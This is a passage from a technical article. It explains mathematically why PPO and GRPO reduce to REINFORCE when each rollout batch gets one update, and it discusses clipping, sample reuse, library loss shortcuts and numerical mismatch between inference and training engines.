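# When PPO and GRPO reduce to REINFORCE: one update per batch, clipping and sample reuse

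## REINFORCE, PPO and GRPO: the parts that matter here

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) and group relative policy optimization (GRPO) are reinforcement learning algorithms that developers use to fine-tune language models. The model writes responses, a scoring system rates them, and the algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make highly rated responses more likely. Both algorithms build on REINFORCE, a much simpler rule from Williams's *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (1992). Their best-known addition is clipping, a limit that lets developers take several training steps on one batch of responses. The clip stays in the code even when developers take only one step per batch, but its effect in that case is not obvious.

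### A language model as a policy

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. A language model with weights $\theta$ is a policy whose actions are tokens (words or pieces of words). Given a prompt $x$ and the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the sampling software draws one. Repeating this until the text ends produces a response $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$. The probability of the response, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

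A reward model, or a program that checks the answer to a maths problem, then gives the whole response a single score $R(x, y)$, with no separate scores for individual tokens. Training adjusts $\theta$ to raise the expected reward $J(\theta)$, the average of $R$ over prompts and the responses the model samples.

Nobody can differentiate through a drawn token or through an answer checker, so REINFORCE takes a detour. Since $\nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi / \pi$, for any prompt

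$$\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(x,y) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

The right-hand side is an average over the model's own responses, so a batch of samples is enough to estimate it. Splitting the log-probability into its tokens and subtracting a reference reward $b$ gives the REINFORCE gradient in its usual form:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[ A \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \Big], \qquad A = R(x,y) - b.$$

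The gradient of a token's log-probability is the direction in weight space that makes the token more likely. The advantage $A$ multiplies this gradient, so its sign determines whether the update makes the token more or less likely, and its magnitude scales the update. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, whether or not it belongs to a good reasoning step. Williams already treated this case, with one reward at the end of an episode and an update that sums over the episode's steps.

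The reference reward $b$ is the baseline. Subtracting it looks as if it should change the answer, and on average it does not. The extra term is $b$ times the expected gradient of the log-probability, and

$$\sum_y \pi_\theta \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta = \sum_y \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0,$$

because probabilities sum to one whatever the weights are. The one condition, which Williams built into his definition, is that $b$ must not depend on the response it applies to.

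The baseline does change how noisy the gradient estimate is. Suppose a model has a single weight and answers "yes" or "no" with probability one half each, and raising the weight favours "yes". The gradient of the log-probability is then $+0.5$ for "yes" and $-0.5$ for "no". If "yes" earns a reward of 11 and "no" a reward of 10, one sample without a baseline gives a gradient of either $5.5$ or $-5$. The average, $0.25$, is correct, but each sample is far from it, and half of them have the wrong sign. With a baseline of 10.5, both samples give exactly $0.25$. In real problems a baseline doesn't remove all the noise, but it reduces it by the same mechanism.

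The REINFORCE gradient is an expectation over responses sampled from the model being updated. Training on such samples is called on-policy, and training on samples from a different or earlier model is called off-policy. OpenAI's *Part 3*, a tutorial chapter on policy optimization, explains that the loss used in code to compute this gradient has the correct gradient only at the current weights and with data from those weights. It warns that after the first step the loss is no longer connected to performance, so a developer can keep lowering it on the same batch while the policy gets much worse.

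### Why developers reuse samples, and how to count updates

Strict REINFORCE samples a batch, takes one step, discards the batch and samples again. This makes training slow because sampling is the slow part. A language model generates tokens one after another, and the hardware keeps reloading the model's weights from memory as it does so, which means memory bandwidth limits the speed. According to *SortedRL* (2026), one round of sampling for a leading reasoning model with 32 billion parameters typically takes 15 to 20 minutes. *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* (2026) reports that generation takes 65–72% of training step time in two settings. The survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) collects earlier measurements of roughly 70%, 85% and, for long outputs, over 90%, all for systems in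 which the update waits until sampling has finished.

Those numbers are a reason to make more than one update per batch, since this spreads the work of generating samples over more updates. The technical report *Limite 1B* (2026) gives this reason for its many updates per batch. Hardware is a second reason. Sampling and gradient computation run best at different batch sizes, so *RAPID* (2025), an algorithm for small language models, samples in large batches and updates in smaller ones.

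Some bookkeeping is needed here. A rollout batch is the set of responses that developers sample from the model before making any update on them. A mini-batch is the part of it that goes into one gradient update, and an epoch is one full pass over the rollout batch. The number of updates per batch, $N$, is the number of optimiser steps on one rollout batch:

$$N = \text{epochs} \times \text{mini-batches per epoch}.$$

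Suppose a developer samples 1,024 responses, splits them into mini-batches of 256 and trains on them for two epochs. Each epoch has $1{,}024 / 256 = 4$ mini-batches, so there are $N = 2 \times 4 = 8$ updates. Only the first is on-policy. By the eighth, the model has already been updated seven times since it generated the responses.

The number of epochs alone does not determine $N$. With one epoch instead of two, each response is used only once, but $N$ is still 4, and three of the four updates use responses from an earlier version of the model. Lambert's *Lecture 4*, a set of course slides, notes that mini-batches alone are enough for clipping to take effect. So "one gradient step per sample", a common way of describing the simple case, is a weaker condition than $N = 1$, which requires the mini-batch to be the whole rollout batch of 1,024 responses. Memory need not prevent this, since training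 software can process the responses in chunks, add up the gradients and take a single optimiser step at the end, which counts as one update regardless of the number of chunks.

### PPO's clipped objective

PPO was designed to make $N > 1$ workable. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) explain in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* that standard policy gradient methods take one update per sample, while PPO's objective allows several epochs of mini-batch updates.

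The first ingredient is the importance ratio, the probability of a sampled token under the current model divided by its probability under the model as it stood before the batch's first update:

$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

The ratio $\rho_t$ comes from importance sampling, a standard way to estimate an average under one distribution using samples from another. Each sample is weighted by $p/q$, where $p$ is its probability under the target distribution and $q$ is its probability under the sampling distribution. Weighting each advantage by $\rho_t$ corrects, at the level of single tokens, for sampling from an older model. But an optimiser that maximises $\rho_t A_t$ without a limit can keep raising the ratio of every token with a positive advantage, moving the policy so far from the older model that the samples no longer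 give reliable estimates.

So PPO maximises this instead:

$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t\big)\Big].$$

The function $\operatorname{clip}$ leaves $\rho_t$ unchanged between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$ and replaces any value outside that range with the nearer endpoint. Schulman and colleagues suggest $\varepsilon = 0.2$, which gives a range of 0.8 to 1.2.

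What the minimum does is easiest to see on a single token. Say the old model gave it a probability of 0.10.

- If the advantage is positive, training pushes the probability up. Past 0.12 the objective becomes the constant $1.2\,A_t$, which has no gradient, and the push stops. If the probability has instead dropped, to 0.07 for example, the token keeps its gradient and training goes on pulling it back up.
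- If the advantage is negative, training pushes the probability down, and the push stops below 0.08. If the probability has risen to 0.13, the gradient stays on and brings it down.

The clip removes a token's gradient only when the token's probability has already moved far enough in the direction its advantage favours. Developers log the share of tokens affected as the clip fraction. In Lambert's debugging checklist, 0% means the clip never acts, and more than 50% means the policy is changing too fast.

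Clipping does not guarantee that the ratio stays inside the range. All tokens share the same weights, so updates on other tokens can push a clipped token's ratio further outside it. The clip also uses the ratio from before each update, so one very large step can move the ratio out of the range, and clipping can take effect only at the next step on the same batch, if there is one.

Separately from the ratios, PPO computes advantages using a value function, an extra model trained alongside the policy to predict the reward still to come at each token. This prediction serves as a learned baseline and gives each token its own advantage, but it requires storing and training another large network.

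### GRPO's group baseline

GRPO drops the value function. For each prompt the model writes a group of $G$ responses with rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$, and the group supplies the baseline:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}.$$

Every token of response $i$ gets this advantage. The objective is otherwise PPO's, with a penalty term at the end. Let $L_i$ be PPO's clipped term averaged over the $|y_i|$ tokens of response $i$, with $A_i$ as the advantage of each token. GRPO averages these values over the group and maximises

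$$J_{\text{GRPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{L_1 + \dots + L_G}{G} - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\Big].$$

Strictly speaking, the group mean breaks Williams's condition, because it includes the reward of the response it applies to. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows that multiplying $R_i - \operatorname{mean}$ by $G/(G-1)$ gives exactly the advantage from a leave-one-out baseline, the average of the *other* rewards in the group, which does satisfy the condition. So before any division by the standard deviation, using the group mean only shrinks the expected gradient, to 7/8 of its size when $G = 8$, and a slightly higher learning rate makes up for this.

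Dividing by the standard deviation, however, changes how much each prompt counts. Suppose there are eight responses, with reward 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If four are correct, the standard deviation is 0.5 and the advantages are $+1$ and $-1$. If only one is correct, the standard deviation is about 0.33, and the correct response gets an advantage of about $+2.65$ while each wrong one gets about $-0.38$. The division therefore scales the first group up by a factor of 2 and the second by about 3. Lambert notes that this favours prompts on which nearly all responses succeed or nearly all fail, though the latter may be the hard problems one most wants the model to learn from. If all eight responses get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the reward contributes nothing to the gradient for that prompt.

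The group baseline and the division don't involve the importance ratio, so they work the same way at $N = 1$ as at $N = 8$.

### Two other limits with similar jobs

The penalty term in GRPO's objective is easy to confuse with clipping, since both keep the model close to another model. The penalty uses the KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero when they match. It compares the current model with a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually a frozen copy from before reinforcement learning began. Clipping compares the current model with the model at the start of each *batch*, so the model can drift a long way over a thousand batches without clipping ever taking effect. The KL penalty limits that drift, with a strength $\beta$ that the developer chooses, and it still applies at $N = 1$. GRPO puts the penalty in the loss, while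 PPO for language models usually subtracts it from the reward before computing advantages. Lambert observes that many developers who train reasoning models now switch it off.

Schulman and colleagues also tried replacing clipping with a KL penalty toward the *old* policy, the one at the start of the batch. They doubled the penalty's coefficient whenever an update had moved the policy well past a target distance and halved it whenever the policy had moved much less. Like clipping, this penalty has no effect on the batch's first update, because the two policies are still identical, so the divergence is at its minimum and the penalty's gradient is zero.

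Gradient-norm clipping is different from PPO's ratio clipping. Before an optimiser step, the training software computes the length of the whole gradient vector and, if it exceeds a threshold $c$, scales the vector down to length $c$. With a threshold of 1, a gradient of length 5 keeps its direction but shrinks to a fifth of its length. The rule doesn't use ratios, advantages or individual tokens, and it can act on any step, including the only step of a batch. A run described as "without clipping" may well still use gradient-norm clipping.

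At $N = 1$, every importance ratio equals one at the only update. This is the middle of the range that PPO's clip leaves unchanged, so the clip has no effect. It remains to explain what is left of PPO at $N = 1$ and, if training stays stable there, what keeps it stable.

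## Proof that one update per batch gives the REINFORCE gradient

With one update per batch, every importance ratio equals one, but the proof has to differentiate PPO's objective before setting the ratio to one. Apart from any KL penalty, the ratio is the only part of the objective that contains the weights $\theta$, so replacing it with one first would leave nothing to differentiate.

### The gradient of the clipped objective

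Take a single token with importance ratio $\rho$ and advantage $A$. Training code treats $A$ as a fixed number, so only $\rho$ depends on the weights. The token adds this to the objective:

$$\ell(\rho, A) = \min\big(\rho A,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A\big).$$

If $A$ is positive, the smaller product is the one with the smaller ratio, so $\ell = A \min(\rho,\, 1+\varepsilon)$. The lower limit $1-\varepsilon$ has no effect, because below it the unclipped ratio is smaller than the clipped one. As a function of $\rho$, $\ell$ has slope $A$ up to $1+\varepsilon$ and slope zero beyond it.

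If $A$ is negative, multiplying by it reverses the order, so the smaller product has the larger ratio. Then $\ell = A \max(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon)$, whose slope in $\rho$ is zero when $\rho < 1-\varepsilon$ and $A$ when $\rho > 1-\varepsilon$.

The ratio's own gradient is simple, because its denominator is a stored number that does not change with $\theta$:

$$\nabla_\theta \rho = \frac{\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{old}}} = \frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{old}}} \cdot \frac{\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta}{\pi_\theta} = \rho\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta.$$

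The chain rule multiplies the two slopes together:

$$\nabla_\theta \ell = I(\rho, A)\; A\; \rho\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}), \qquad I(\rho, A) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } A > 0 \text{ and } \rho > 1+\varepsilon, \\ 0 & \text{if } A < 0 \text{ and } \rho < 1-\varepsilon, \\ 1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The indicator $I$ is the whole effect of clipping on the gradient. (Exactly at the two endpoints the slope is undefined and software picks a value, but a ratio of one is a distance $\varepsilon$ from both.)

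*Train Less, Learn More* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives a shorter formula, an indicator that checks only whether $\rho \le 1+\varepsilon$, whatever the sign of the advantage. The formula comes from taking the minimum of the two ratios before multiplying by $A$, which is valid only when $A$ is positive. For a token with a negative advantage and a ratio of 1.3, it removes the gradient, while PPO keeps it and pushes the probability back down. At a ratio of 0.7, it keeps the gradient and PPO removes it. The two formulas agree at a ratio of one, so the error does not affect the result that follows.

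### Setting the ratio to one

Before the first update on a batch, the current model and the old model are the same, $\theta = \theta_{\text{old}}$, and every ratio equals one. One lies strictly between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, so the indicator is 1 for either sign of the advantage, and

$$\nabla_\theta \ell \,\big|_{\theta = \theta_{\text{old}}} = 1 \cdot A \cdot 1 \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta = A\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta.$$

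This is REINFORCE's term for one token. Summing it over tokens and responses gives the REINFORCE gradient with a baseline, apart from the weights that each algorithm puts on tokens and prompts. If the developer takes one step and then discards the batch, this is the only gradient computed from that batch. The step moves the ratios away from one, but only after the gradient has been computed.

The proof does not depend on the size of $\varepsilon$. Suppose two training runs have the same starting weights and random seed, but one uses $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and the other $\varepsilon = 0.001$. At $N = 1$ their first gradients are identical, so the optimiser takes the same step in both runs. The two models then sample the same responses, and the runs stay identical to the end of training, apart from rounding. This is true even with Adam, which keeps running averages of past gradients, because those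 gradients are the same in both runs. Any difference between clip ranges in an experiment at $N = 1$ is therefore noise.

The identity also holds for the first update of every batch when $N$ is larger. Markowitz and Staley (2023), in *Clipped-Objective Policy Gradients for Pessimistic Policy Optimization*, compare PPO with a variant that applies the same clip to the plain log-probability objective. Where the clip doesn't act, the two gradients differ by the factor $\pi_{\text{old}}/\pi_\theta$. This factor equals 1 on a batch's first update, so the gradients are identical there and diverge afterwards.

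Another of PPO's approximations becomes exact at $N = 1$. Markowitz and Staley show that the exact gradient for samples from an older policy contains products of ratios over many steps. PPO keeps only one ratio per action, which adds bias but avoids the very noisy products. At $N = 1$ every ratio is one, so dropping the other ratios doesn't change the gradient.

### Why the loss can read zero

GRPO's training log can be alarming for anyone used to ordinary supervised training, where a loss of zero means that there is nothing left to learn. With every ratio equal to one, the clipped term of each token in response $i$ is simply $A_i$, and so is the average over the response. Leaving out the KL penalty, the objective for one prompt is then

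$$\frac{A_1 + \dots + A_G}{G} = 0,$$

because subtracting the group mean makes the advantages add up to zero. The loss is minus this number, so at $N = 1$ it reads zero at every step, whether the model is improving or getting worse.

In the gradient, however, each $A_i$ multiplies the gradient of its own response's log-probability. These vectors point in different directions, so the terms don't cancel. The FAQ of Swift, a toolkit for fine-tuning language models, says that a loss of zero, near zero or below zero is normal.

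The loss is also zero when the gradient really has vanished, as it does for a prompt whose responses all earn the same reward. In Zhang and colleagues' runs on models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, this happened for more than 35% of prompts. The reward curve and the gradient norm can reveal such a problem, but the loss can't because it is zero either way.

The loss can be nonzero if the code averages over all tokens in the group instead of first averaging within each response, because longer responses then count for more. For example, a 100-token response with advantage $+1$ and a 300-token response with advantage $-1$ give an objective of $(100 - 300)/400 = -0.5$, so the loss is $+0.5$. This value comes from the difference in length and doesn't measure progress either.

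### A worked example

As an example, suppose a model has a single weight $\theta$ and answers "yes" with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$ and "no" otherwise. It starts at $\theta = 0$, so $p = 0.5$. The developer samples four responses, three "yes" with reward 1 each and one "no" with reward 0. The mean reward is 0.75, so each "yes" has an advantage of $+0.25$ and the "no" has $-0.75$. The developer does not divide the advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards. The step size is 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.2$.

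The gradient of the log-probability is $1-p$ for "yes" and $-p$ for "no". At the start both have size 0.5, and the REINFORCE gradient, averaged over the four samples, is

$$\tfrac{1}{4}\big[3 \times 0.25 \times 0.5 + (-0.75)\times(-0.5)\big] = \tfrac{1}{4}\big[0.375 + 0.375\big] = 0.1875.$$

The gradient of the clipped objective is also 0.1875, because the ratio and the indicator that multiply each term both equal one. Making only this one update on the batch is therefore the same as running REINFORCE.

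Now suppose the developer keeps updating on the same four samples. Each row of the table shows the state just before an update. The last column is for a separate run that reuses the batch with the plain log-probability loss, which has no ratio or clip.

| Update | $\theta$ | Ratio, yes | Ratio, no | Clipped loss | Clipped gradient | Plain gradient (separate run) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
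| 2 | 0.1875 | 1.09 | 0.91 | −0.035 | 0.1859 | 0.1875 |
| 3 | 0.3734 | 1.18 | 0.82 | −0.069 | 0.1811 | 0.1875 |
| 4 | 0.5545 | 1.27 | 0.73 | −0.075 | 0 | 0.1875 |

Up to the third update both ratios are still inside the range from 0.8 to 1.2, and the clipped gradient falls only slightly. The third update carries both of them out of the range, each on the side its advantage favours. The indicator is then zero for all four samples, and so is the fourth gradient. With plain gradient steps the model stays at $p = 0.635$ however many more updates the developer makes on this batch. (Adam would coast a little further on the momentum from earlier steps.)

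The plain loss has no such stopping point. As $p$ rises, the push from the "yes" samples shrinks and the push from the "no" sample grows by the same amount, so the gradient stays at 0.1875. After 20 updates on the same four samples, the model answers "yes" with probability 0.977. Clipping can therefore matter a great deal when samples are reused, but the first update is exactly the same under both methods.

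### The conditions

The proof requires $\theta = \theta_{\text{old}}$ when the gradient is computed, so it covers only one optimiser step per rollout batch. If a developer splits the batch into mini-batches and takes a step on each, only the first step meets this condition, even in a single epoch.

A trainer that accumulates gradients over chunks meets the condition only if each step covers exactly one rollout batch, and misaligned settings can break this without anyone noticing. Suppose the trainer accumulates four chunks per step but samples fresh responses after every three. Its first step uses all three chunks of the first batch and one chunk of the second. The weights have then changed before it reaches the second batch's other two chunks, so those chunks are off-policy.

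The old probabilities must also come from the same network and the same arithmetic as the current ones. Sampling software and training software usually compute slightly different probabilities even with identical weights, as Hotaj explains in a step-by-step derivation of GRPO, so the ratio between them is not exactly one even before any update. Recomputing the old probabilities with the training software makes the ratio one, so clipping has no effect. The update then has REINFORCE's formula, but its samples are not strictly on-policy because they come from the sampler's slightly different distribution.

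Dropout, which switches off a random part of the network in each forward pass, must also be off. With dropout on, two passes with the same weights give different probabilities for the same token. The ratios then vary around one, and if they vary enough, clipping can affect a batch's only update.

### The shortcut in library code

Hugging Face's library TRL, which many developers use to run GRPO, builds the identity into its loss. According to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* for version 0.14.0, the trainer makes only one update per generation, as in the original GRPO paper, which allows a simpler loss without the clip. For each token this loss contains

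$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\big[\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big]_{\text{no grad}}}\, A.$$

The denominator is the same probability as the numerator, but the software treats it as a constant when differentiating. In code, the trainer takes the token's log-probability `x` and computes `exp(x - x.detach())`, where `detach` makes the constant copy. The difference is always zero, so the exponential is always one, but its gradient is $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$. According to a comment in a copy of the trainer's code on Hugging Face, subtracting the detached copy preserves the gradient. Hotaj admits that dividing a probability by itself may look silly, but shows that putting the old policy in the denominator then gives the importance ratio.

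With the shortcut, the trainer doesn't have to store old probabilities or run another forward pass to get them. Later versions of TRL also offer the clipped objective for developers who want several updates per generation. The number of passes defaults to one, and Hugging Face notes that the clipped objective then simplifies to the original form.

Keeping the shortcut while spreading a batch over several optimiser steps would be a mistake. A probability divided by its own copy equals one however far the model has moved, so clipping would never take effect and nothing would correct for stale samples. Training would reuse samples with the plain loss, as in the last column of the table, and the logged ratio would not reveal this because it would stay at one.

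### What remains of GRPO and PPO

Hotaj's conclusion that GRPO and PPO are nothing but an effort to mitigate off-policy behaviour fits the ratio and the clip, which drop out of the gradient when the samples are on-policy. Several other parts of the two algorithms remain and make the $N = 1$ version differ from textbook REINFORCE.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation remains in the gradient, and it can change the final policy. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) found evidence of this in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, where they rely on the identity and use each batch for one on-policy update. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model to choose among four answers, with a bonus for differing from the other responses in the group. With four responses per prompt, the trained model chose the best answer with probability 0.878 without the division and 0.695 with it.

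With rewards of this kind, each response affects the rewards of other responses in its group. The group mean then depends on the response in a way that breaks Williams's condition, and Gao and colleagues prove that this changes the direction of the expected gradient. In one experiment, they asked the model to reproduce how people in various countries answer survey questions, with two samples per question. GRPO's error on unseen questions rose from 0.20 to 0.53 within 50 steps and was still 0.49 after 200. With a corrected advantage, the error fell to 0.08. The experiment used each batch for only one update ($N = 1$), so neither clipping nor sample reuse contributed to the failure.

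Length normalisation also remains. GRPO divides the sum of each response's per-token terms by the number of tokens in the response, while REINFORCE only sums them. With an advantage of $+1$, each token gets a weight of 0.01 in a 100-token response and 0.001 in a 1,000-token response. Tokens in short correct responses are therefore reinforced more than tokens in long ones, and tokens in long wrong responses are penalised less than tokens in short ones. Hugging Face dropped the division from TRL's version of the loss because of this length bias.

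The KL penalty toward the reference model also keeps its gradient, if the developer uses one. In recent versions of TRL it is off unless the user sets its coefficient, according to Hugging Face. Its usual form shows again why a factor of one can matter. With $u = \pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta$ for the sampled token, GRPO estimates the divergence as $k = u - 1 - \log u$, and

$$\nabla_\theta k = (1-u)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta.$$

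Averaged over tokens from $\pi_\theta$, this is the gradient of $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, which has its two arguments the wrong way round. Hotaj describes a correction from the model DeepSeek-V3.2, which multiplies $k$ by the importance ratio to allow for responses from an older policy. At $N = 1$ the ratio is one and the logged penalty doesn't change. But differentiating the product adds $k\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, and the total becomes

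$$(k + 1 - u)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta = \log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta,$$

whose average is the gradient of the intended $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$. So the correction is worth having even when no sample is old.

PPO, finally, keeps its value function, or critic. It usually computes advantages by generalized advantage estimation (GAE). With $V_t$ for the critic's prediction before token $t$ and $r_t$ for the reward at that token,

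$$A_t = \sum_{k \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^k\, \delta_{t+k}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma V_{t+1} - V_t,$$

where $\gamma$ discounts later rewards and $\lambda$ sets how much the estimate leans on the critic. If both equal one, the predictions in the sum cancel in pairs. What is left is the reward actually received from token $t$ on, minus $V_t$. Since $V_t$ depends only on the prompt and the earlier tokens, it is a legitimate baseline, and PPO at $N = 1$ is REINFORCE with a learned baseline.

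With $\lambda$ below one, the critic's predictions replace part of the actual reward. Markowitz and Staley point out that this substitution adds bias but reduces noise, whereas a baseline adds no bias. The algorithm is then an actor-critic method, in effect the older algorithm A2C, and researchers have also tested this equivalence in code. Cutting $N$ to one usually reduces the critic's training as well, because most implementations update the critic in the same loop. If a PPO run gets worse at $N = 1$, a poorly trained critic may be the cause.

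### Several updates with small steps

For $N > 1$, the gradients after the first are no longer REINFORCE gradients. Two theoretical results from 2026 show that the difference can still be slight when the steps are small.

Gao and colleagues study fixed points, the policies at which the expected update is zero. They prove that for any advantage, any $\varepsilon > 0$ and any number of epochs, the clipped update with small enough steps has the same fixed points as the plain one. The proof again starts from the ratio, which is one at the start of a batch, so no sample is clipped and the expected gradient is the plain gradient. If that gradient is zero, the first step doesn't change the policy, so the ratios stay at one and the later steps don't change it either. If the gradient is not zero, every small enough step raises the expected objective, so the final policy must differ from the starting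 one.

The location of the fixed points does not determine whether training reaches them. For example, the function $-x^2/2$ has its maximum at $x = 0$. Gradient ascent with step size $\eta$ turns $x$ into $(1-\eta)x$, so zero is a fixed point for every $\eta$. Starting from $x = 1$, a step size of $\eta = 0.5$ gives 0.5, 0.25 and so on toward zero, while $\eta = 3$ gives $-2$, $4$ and $-8$. Collapse during training is a failure like the one with $\eta = 3$, which the proposition excludes by assuming small steps.

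Gao and colleagues say their proof does not cover the early phase, when the clip is active, or the noise in a finite batch. They simulate both effects for a policy over four answers. With exact expectations and four steps per batch, the clip acted on between 54% and 100% of samples early on, depending on the set-up, yet every run reached the fixed point of the plain update. This is encouraging, but their step size shrank from 10 to about 0.24 over the run, which helps any method converge.

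With batches of 256 sampled responses and a constant learning rate, the policy ended further from the fixed point when each batch was reused for more steps. The distance, summed over the four answer probabilities, was at most 0.008 with one step per batch, 0.025 with four and 0.074 with eight. The later steps fit random variation in the particular batch and push the policy toward fewer answers. This happened with the clip on, and at most 2.9% of samples were clipped. The simulations include no run with reuse and without the clip, so they don't measure how much the clip helped.

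Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, follow the whole path of training, in a simplified model. They study how an unreliable answer checker affects GRPO, and treat a prompt as a choice among a few ways of solving it, some correct and some wrong. Let $m$ be the total probability of a wrong solution. In the simplest version, with one correct and one wrong option, the average motion is

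$$\dot m = -\eta\, \frac{\Delta}{\sigma}\, m^2 (1-m)^2,$$

where $\Delta$ is the checker's true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Wrong solutions die out if the checker is better than chance and take over if it is worse. Rad and colleagues find that when $\eta$ is far smaller than $\varepsilon$, importance ratios and clipping change this motion only by terms of order $\eta^2$.

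One update of size $\eta$ changes a ratio by an amount proportional to $\eta$. The next gradient therefore differs from the first by order $\eta$, and the next step, which is $\eta$ times the gradient, differs by order $\eta^2$. In the worked example, with a step size of 0.01 instead of 1, the ratio for "yes" is 1.0075 after eight updates on the same four samples. Clipping would start after about 220 updates.

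In this regime, reusing a batch has nearly the same effect as taking a larger step. Eight updates of size 0.01 on the same batch bring $\theta$ to 0.015, and so does a single REINFORCE update of size 0.08. Raising the number of epochs at a fixed learning rate therefore raises the effective learning rate, which amplifies the batch's sampling noise along with its signal. Rad and colleagues treat that noise as a separate random term, proportional to $\eta$ and inversely proportional to the square root of the group size, which the averaged equation omits.

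It is hard to tell from a real run's settings whether its steps are small in this sense. The $\eta$ in the theory acts directly on the scores behind a handful of probabilities, while a language model's learning rate acts on billions of weights, and tiny changes in each can add up to a large change in one token's probability. The clip fraction gives a partial check. If it is well above zero, many ratios have moved by at least $\varepsilon$ within a single batch, and an expansion for small ratio changes no longer describes the run.

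## When the ratio is not really one: differences between sampling and training software

Most training systems are not strictly on-policy even at $N = 1$, because they run two different programs on the same weights. A fast inference engine, such as vLLM or SGLang, generates the responses, and a training engine, such as FSDP or Megatron, computes the gradients. The probabilities they give the same token usually differ only slightly, but occasionally they differ a lot. In a blog post describing this training–inference mismatch, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) reported finding tokens to which vLLM gave probability 1 and FSDP gave probability 0.

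### Where the differences come from

Computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives an extreme example: $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ gives 0, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ gives 0.1. A language model's forward pass contains a huge number of additions, and their order depends on the kernels, the small GPU programs that carry out operations such as matrix multiplication. Inference and training engines use different kernels because they handle different workloads.

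Even a single inference engine can give the same token different probabilities in the same context. Many kernels change their order of addition with the number of requests they process together, so a token's probability depends on how busy the server is. Thinking Machines gave a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters the same prompt about Richard Feynman 1,000 times, always taking the most probable token, and got 80 different answers. The answers were all identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as his birthplace and 8 with "New York City". With kernels that keep the same order for any batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. Splitting a model across a different number of GPUs also changes the order. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* addresses this with special kernels.

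Differences in numerical precision can make the gap much larger. Some developers sample in FP8, an 8-bit number format, because it is faster, but train in the 16-bit format BF16. *AIS* (Zhou, Shao and colleagues, 2026) reports that this combination can make training collapse, and that the size of the mismatch changes during training.

In mixture-of-experts models, a tiny numerical difference can also change which parts of the network process a token, because a router in each expert layer picks the few sub-networks ("experts") with the highest scores. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared the raw outputs of the two engines. In a dense model, which has no router, the differences were small and consistent with rounding. In a mixture-of-experts model, most differences were also small, but a minority were very large, and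 these became more common as the engines chose different experts in more layers.

### Mismatch times staleness

Let $\mu_{\text{old}}$ be the distribution that the inference engine samples from, and let $\pi$ stand for probabilities from the training engine, as before. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, split the full ratio for a token into two factors:

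$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\mu_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} = \underbrace{\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\mu_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}}_{\text{mismatch, } k_t} \times \underbrace{\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}}_{\text{staleness, } \rho_t}.$$

The factor $\rho_t$ is the importance ratio from the earlier sections. The mismatch factor $k_t$ compares two programs running the same weights, and it can differ from 1 before any update.

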